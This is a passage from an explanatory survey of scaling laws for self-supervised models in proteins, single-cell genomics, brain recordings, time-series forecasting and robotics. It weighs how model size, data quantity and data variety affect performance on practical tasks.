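A score near zero suggests that the mutation is harmless, and a strongly negative score suggests damage.

Bigger models eventually do worse at predicting protein fitness. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six sizes of ESM-2 on 154 experiments, and the model with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 and 15 billion. For PTEN, a heavily studied protein, the best model had only 150 million parameters. Its ranking of the mutations had a correlation of 0.55 with their measured effect on cell growth, where 1 would be a perfect match. The smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest both scored below 0.3.

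A model's scores can fail to separate harmless mutations from damaging ones if the model is too weak or too confident. If a weak model gives each of the 20 amino acids a probability of 5% at some position, every mutation there scores 0. If a very confident model gives the natural amino acid 99% and shares the rest equally, every mutation scores about −7.5. If a model instead gives 30% to the natural amino acid, 20% to a similar one and 0.5% to a very different one, the two mutations get usefully different scores of −0.4 and −4.1.

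Hou and colleagues found that predictions were best when a model gave the natural amino acids a typical probability of about 30%. At that level, all sizes of ESM-2 did about equally well. Larger models exceed 30% more often because training rewards giving the natural sequence a higher probability, so a lower loss can make a model less useful.

More data haven't solved the problem. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (2025) introduced ProGen3, a family of models that generate proteins. Its developers drew the training data from 3.4 billion curated proteins, fitted their own compute-optimal scaling laws and scaled the models up to 46 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues (2026) report that the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters predict the effects of mutations better than those with 10 and 46 billion.

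*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) varied the data instead, using models trained on yearly snapshots of one protein database from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy on ProteinGym showed no clear scaling law. The paper's interpretation is that the field hasn't reached the point where more data stop helping, but the lack of a trend could also mean that extra sequences do little for this task.

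Small models such as EVE, which must be trained separately on each family of related proteins, provide the baseline. Hou and colleagues took the 10% of positions where each model was most confident of the natural amino acid and counted how many of the 19 possible mutations at each position had proved harmful in the laboratory. The average was 8.5 for the smallest ESM-2, 9.0 for the largest and 12.8 for EVE. Making ESM-2 almost 2,000 times larger therefore helped far less than training on a protein's relatives.

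A model's built-in score may not use everything the model has learned. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned several models to predict how brightly mutants of a fluorescent protein glow. Their model with 10.7 billion parameters scored 0.69, compared with 0.65 for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 trained with the same compute, so a large model did not do worse when it had labelled examples, though their models with 470 million parameters scored 0.67. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) scored ProteinGym mutations from each layer of several protein models and found that the last layers of the largest ones add little, so much of their extra depth does not help on this task.

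### Single cells

Laboratories can now measure which genes are active in an individual cell. Geneformer, a model trained on these measurements, treats each cell like a sentence, with genes in place of words. It ranks the cell's genes by how active they are compared with their usual level, so an unusually active gene comes near the front even if many other genes are always more active in absolute terms. During training, 15% of the genes are hidden and the model learns to predict them.

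In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained larger versions of Geneformer on about 104 million human cells, or 150 billion gene tokens. The loss on held-out cells fell as a power law in the number of parameters, and larger models learned more from each token, as larger models do with text.

They also tested the models on four questions about genes, such as which ones a particular protein controls. Without fine-tuning, the largest model (316 million parameters) beat standard statistical methods trained on labelled examples. The 104-million-parameter model needed a few examples to beat them, and the original 10-million-parameter Geneformer needed full fine-tuning. But the original also differed in its training data (about 30 million cells) and had a shorter input, so this comparison doesn't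 isolate the effect of size.

By contrast, the evidence on data suggests that scaling has limited benefit. In *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, DenAdel and colleagues (2026) pre-trained 400 models on subsets of 22.2 million cells and ran 6,400 tests, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. Performance tended to plateau with only a fraction of the available cells. Some current collections hold more than 100 million cells. If models trained on those collections plateau in the same way, most of the added cells have brought little benefit.

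Both findings can be true. Chen and colleagues measured a power law in model size, mainly using the loss, whereas DenAdel and colleagues varied the data and measured performance on tasks. A model could keep getting better at predicting hidden genes after it had learned everything that helps identify a cell type.

Chen and colleagues offer evidence that more varied data helps. They trained a model with about 40 million parameters on their older collection and another on an equal number of tokens from the newer, more diverse one, and the second reached a lower pre-training loss. But each model's loss was measured on its own collection, and the newer cells might be easier to predict. A test on one shared set of cells would be more convincing.

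Geneformer has had mixed results against simple methods. Even after training on only a tenth of the cells, it did much better on its training task than a rule that picks the gene most often found at the hidden position. On practical tasks, however, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) found in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* that simpler methods could outperform Geneformer and another model, scGPT, when the two models were used without fine-tuning. Performance without fine-tuning matters because a biologist looking for unknown cell types has no labels to fine-tune on.

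One reason is the batch effect: two laboratories can measure the same kind of cell and get different numbers because they used different equipment or preserved the sample differently. *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics* (2026) compared Geneformer-style models trained on small and very large collections. The models were consistently worse at removing batch effects than methods designed for that purpose. They also tended to predict the same genes repeatedly, even though a gene can appear only once in a cell's ranking.

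Chen and colleagues, who developed Geneformer, report the reverse. In their tests, the model grouped cells by type better without fine-tuning than two common correction methods did. They acknowledge that its descriptions of cells still varied with the sequencing method until they fine-tuned it. More independent tests of the larger models would help settle the matter.

### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, intracranial EEG uses electrodes implanted inside the skull, and finer probes pick up spikes, the firing of individual neurons. Researchers train a foundation model on recordings pooled from many people or animals, usually by having it fill in hidden stretches of signal. They then train it to decode something, such as an intended movement.

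The most systematic scaling study is *DIVER-1* (2025), which varied data, model size, training time and the number of people recorded for intracranial EEG, with models of up to 1.82 billion parameters. Earlier work had often relied on about 40 hours of recordings of children watching films. The DIVER-1 team found that data was the main limit and recommends collecting more recordings first, then training for longer, and adding parameters last. The formula that Bryant and Liu proposed for expensive data leads to similar advice.

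More recordings help with decoding, but slowly. *BaRISTA* (2025) reports better decoding of intracranial EEG as the share of the pre-training data it used rose from 5%. *iBrain* (2026) reports that as pre-training data increased from 500 to 7,160 hours, the share of variation its model explained rose from 88.2% to 91.4% on MC-Maze and from 88.7% to 90.3% on Area2-Bump, two standard tests based on neural recordings.

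*iBrain* calls these gains modest and less pronounced than in other fields, but the comparison depends on the measure used. On MC-Maze, the unexplained part fell by about a quarter, from 11.8% to 8.6%, an average fall of 8% for each doubling of the data. On Area2-Bump, the average was 4%. The data law that Kaplan and colleagues found for text implies a 6% fall in loss for each doubling. These measures aren't equivalent, but slow proportional improvement is normal in scaling. It is more worrying that the gains shrank after 2,000 hours.

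The team suggests that hours are a poor measure of the data because recordings from one person in one session repeat much of the same information. If so, 100 hours from 50 people would be more useful than 100 hours from five. But recordings from more people are also harder to combine. Surgeons place electrodes where a patient's treatment requires them, so the tenth electrode in one patient may lie in a different brain region from the tenth in another. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from many brain regions in animals, also identifies differences between sessions and subjects as a central obstacle to scaling.

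*iMINDBench* (2026) compares intracranial EEG from several institutions. Extra labelled data from the same recording session improved decoding most, while data from elsewhere gave smaller gains that depended on the task. The recordings differed in electrode size and position, amplifiers, and background noise, and the experiments didn't separate the effects of these differences.

More varied pre-training data can still help in scalp EEG. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) trained the INCEPT model on portions of about 11,000 hours of recordings. Extra data helped most on a test of emotions recorded with a different arrangement of electrodes, and less on a test that resembled the clinical recordings used for training. The extra data seems to have made the model less dependent on one recording set-up.

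In *iMINDBench*, a simple baseline that breaks each signal into its frequencies over short windows of time was competitive with pre-trained models that work on the raw signal. It was especially competitive when there were few labelled examples, which is when pre-training is supposed to help most.

A controlled study of scalp EEG suggests that the training task may be the problem. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), the researchers compared published models with untrained copies of the same networks. The gain from pre-training showed no association with the number of parameters, the hours of data or the compute. Published models differ in many ways that could hide a trend, so the team also trained one network of 25.2 million parameters with the same recipe on different collections:

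- A large archive of hospital recordings served as the standard.
- A collection of 615 hours came entirely from people imagining movements. It gave the smallest gain on tests of imagined movement.
- A mixture of 769 hours from 23 collections included, without labels, the very recordings used in six of the tests. On those tests of imagined movement, it beat the hospital archive by 0.010 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

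Training on the test recordings themselves should have helped much more if a lack of suitable data had been the limit. Similar data did help on two clinical tests whose recordings came from the same hospital as the archive, where training on the archive beat training on the mixture by 0.09. The team concludes that closely matched data help only where the training task already teaches something useful.

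Pre-training on data that kept only the strength of each frequency and the relations between channels also worked as well as pre-training on the original recordings, even at larger scales. The network may be learning little beyond what the simple frequency methods already measure. Imagining a hand movement changes the signal only slightly, so a network can restore most of a hidden stretch of the recording without representing that change.

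### Time series

A forecasting model predicts the next values in a series of measurements, such as a shop's daily sales or a city's hourly electricity use. Until recently, people usually fitted a separate model to each series. A time-series foundation model trains on many series from different fields and then forecasts series that were not in its training data.

Chronos, a well-known time-series model, turns numbers into tokens by rescaling each series and assigning each value to one of a fixed set of ranges. If one shop sells 80, 100 and 120 umbrellas and another sells 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000, dividing by each shop's average gives 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for both. The model then receives the same input for both shops, so it can apply what it learned from one to the other. It trains on the tokens with the same cross-entropy loss as a language model.

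Earlier studies had found that the loss of time series models falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, but they tested on series from the same sources as the training data. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) also tested on series from sources the models had not trained on, and found similar scaling in both cases. This matters because a company usually wants forecasts for its own data, which no public collection includes.

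Special design features of two leading forecasting models improved results mainly on familiar sources, and made performance on unfamiliar ones improve more slowly with scale. In the fields that Hestness and colleagues studied, the network's design did not change the rate of improvement. A developer comparing forecasting designs on familiar data could therefore pick one that improves more slowly on unfamiliar data.

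A power law in the loss doesn't show that a model forecasts better than simple methods do. For electricity, repeating the values from the same hour last week is already a decent forecast, and for share prices, today's price is hard to beat. The average loss over thousands of series can fall because the model has improved on the few with complicated but regular patterns. To show a practical gain, researchers need to compare models of each size with these simple methods, series by series.

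### Robots, games and cars

Robot data are among the most expensive to collect, because a person usually has to guide the robot through each task. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict the person's actions from the camera images. Those actions serve as labels, so this isn't strictly self-supervised learning, but it raises the same questions about scale.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the number of rooms and objects separately from the number of demonstrations. The robot's performance with new objects, in new rooms, or both improved roughly as a power law in the number of training objects, rooms, or object-room pairs, respectively. With rooms and objects held fixed, performance followed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. A team collecting 1,000 demonstrations would therefore do better to record 10 in each of 100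 kitchens than 100 in each of 10 kitchens, as long as 10 demonstrations per kitchen are enough to show the task.

This is the clearest separation of variety from quantity in any of these fields, and the test measured success in unfamiliar places, which is what a robot's owner wants. The forecasts are less secure. The team predicted that a robot would need 1,191 combinations of room and object to score 0.99 out of 1 on putting a computer mouse in its place. The curve behind that prediction has only six points, which the team judged too few to estimate an irreducible error, so the prediction assumes that there is none. If a weak gripper or a poor camera causes some of the failures, adding more rooms and objects will not remove them.

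For video games, recordings of people playing supply data much more cheaply. Pearce and colleagues found power laws both for imitating players and for world models, which predict what happens next in the game. The tokenizer, the task and the network design all strongly affected the constants in these laws, so a developer can't carry over the best model size from one task or design to another. The laws also describe prediction error, and lower error need not mean proportionally better play, because a small error in an action can take the player somewhere no human player went, where the model has little to imitate.

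Developers can check this for driving models by letting them control a simulated car. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites work by Baniodeh and colleagues, who found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, both when the model predicted recorded driving and when its own actions affected what happened next.

*DriveVLA-W0* also returns to self-supervision. A driving model that learns only from a person's actions gets just a few numbers as feedback for each detailed camera image. *DriveVLA-W0* adds a world-modelling task, with targets taken from the car's own recordings, and reports that this made extra data more valuable. Training can then resemble language modelling, where every token provides a target, more closely than ordinary imitation learning does.

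### When the recipe carries over

The protein and robot experiments give the best evidence that more data helps only if it contains something new. Cheng and colleagues kept model size and training length fixed and changed only the collection of proteins, while the robot study kept rooms and objects fixed and added demonstrations. In both, repeating familiar material eventually stopped helping, while new material still helped. Early plateaus in single-cell models and shrinking gains in *iBrain* fit the same pattern, but neither result proves that a lack of variety was the cause.

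Variety helps only if the model can relate one source to another. The letter for an amino acid means the same thing in every database, so developers could add billions of proteins from soil and seawater without first correcting for differences in laboratory equipment. But an electrode's signal depends on the patient, the surgeon and the amplifier, and a cell's gene counts depend on the preparation method. In these fields, standardising measurements may help more than collecting another large dataset. The evidence here is weaker, because nobody has varied the differences between recordings one at a time.

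Another condition is that doing the training task well must require the knowledge users want. ESM-2 is the best test of this. Its models kept improving at predicting structure, but the largest fell behind at predicting the effects of mutations. Size and data can't explain the difference, because both results come from the same models, trained on the same proteins. Knowing which positions touch helps a model fill in a hidden amino acid, but extreme confidence in the natural amino acid lowers the loss while hiding which mutations matter. The EEG experiment that included its own test recordings suggests a similar mismatch.

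Finally, a large model must have something left to learn that a simpler method misses. ESMFold2 can match a system that searches for a protein's relatives, without doing the search. In intracranial EEG, splitting the signal into frequencies already captures much of what current models provide.

A team entering a new field can check most of this before paying for a large run. It can train a few small models on equal amounts of data, some from a few sources and others from many, then compare each with the best simple method on the final task. If the loss falls but the task score doesn't improve, a larger model probably won't help until the team changes the training task or how it reads out the answer.
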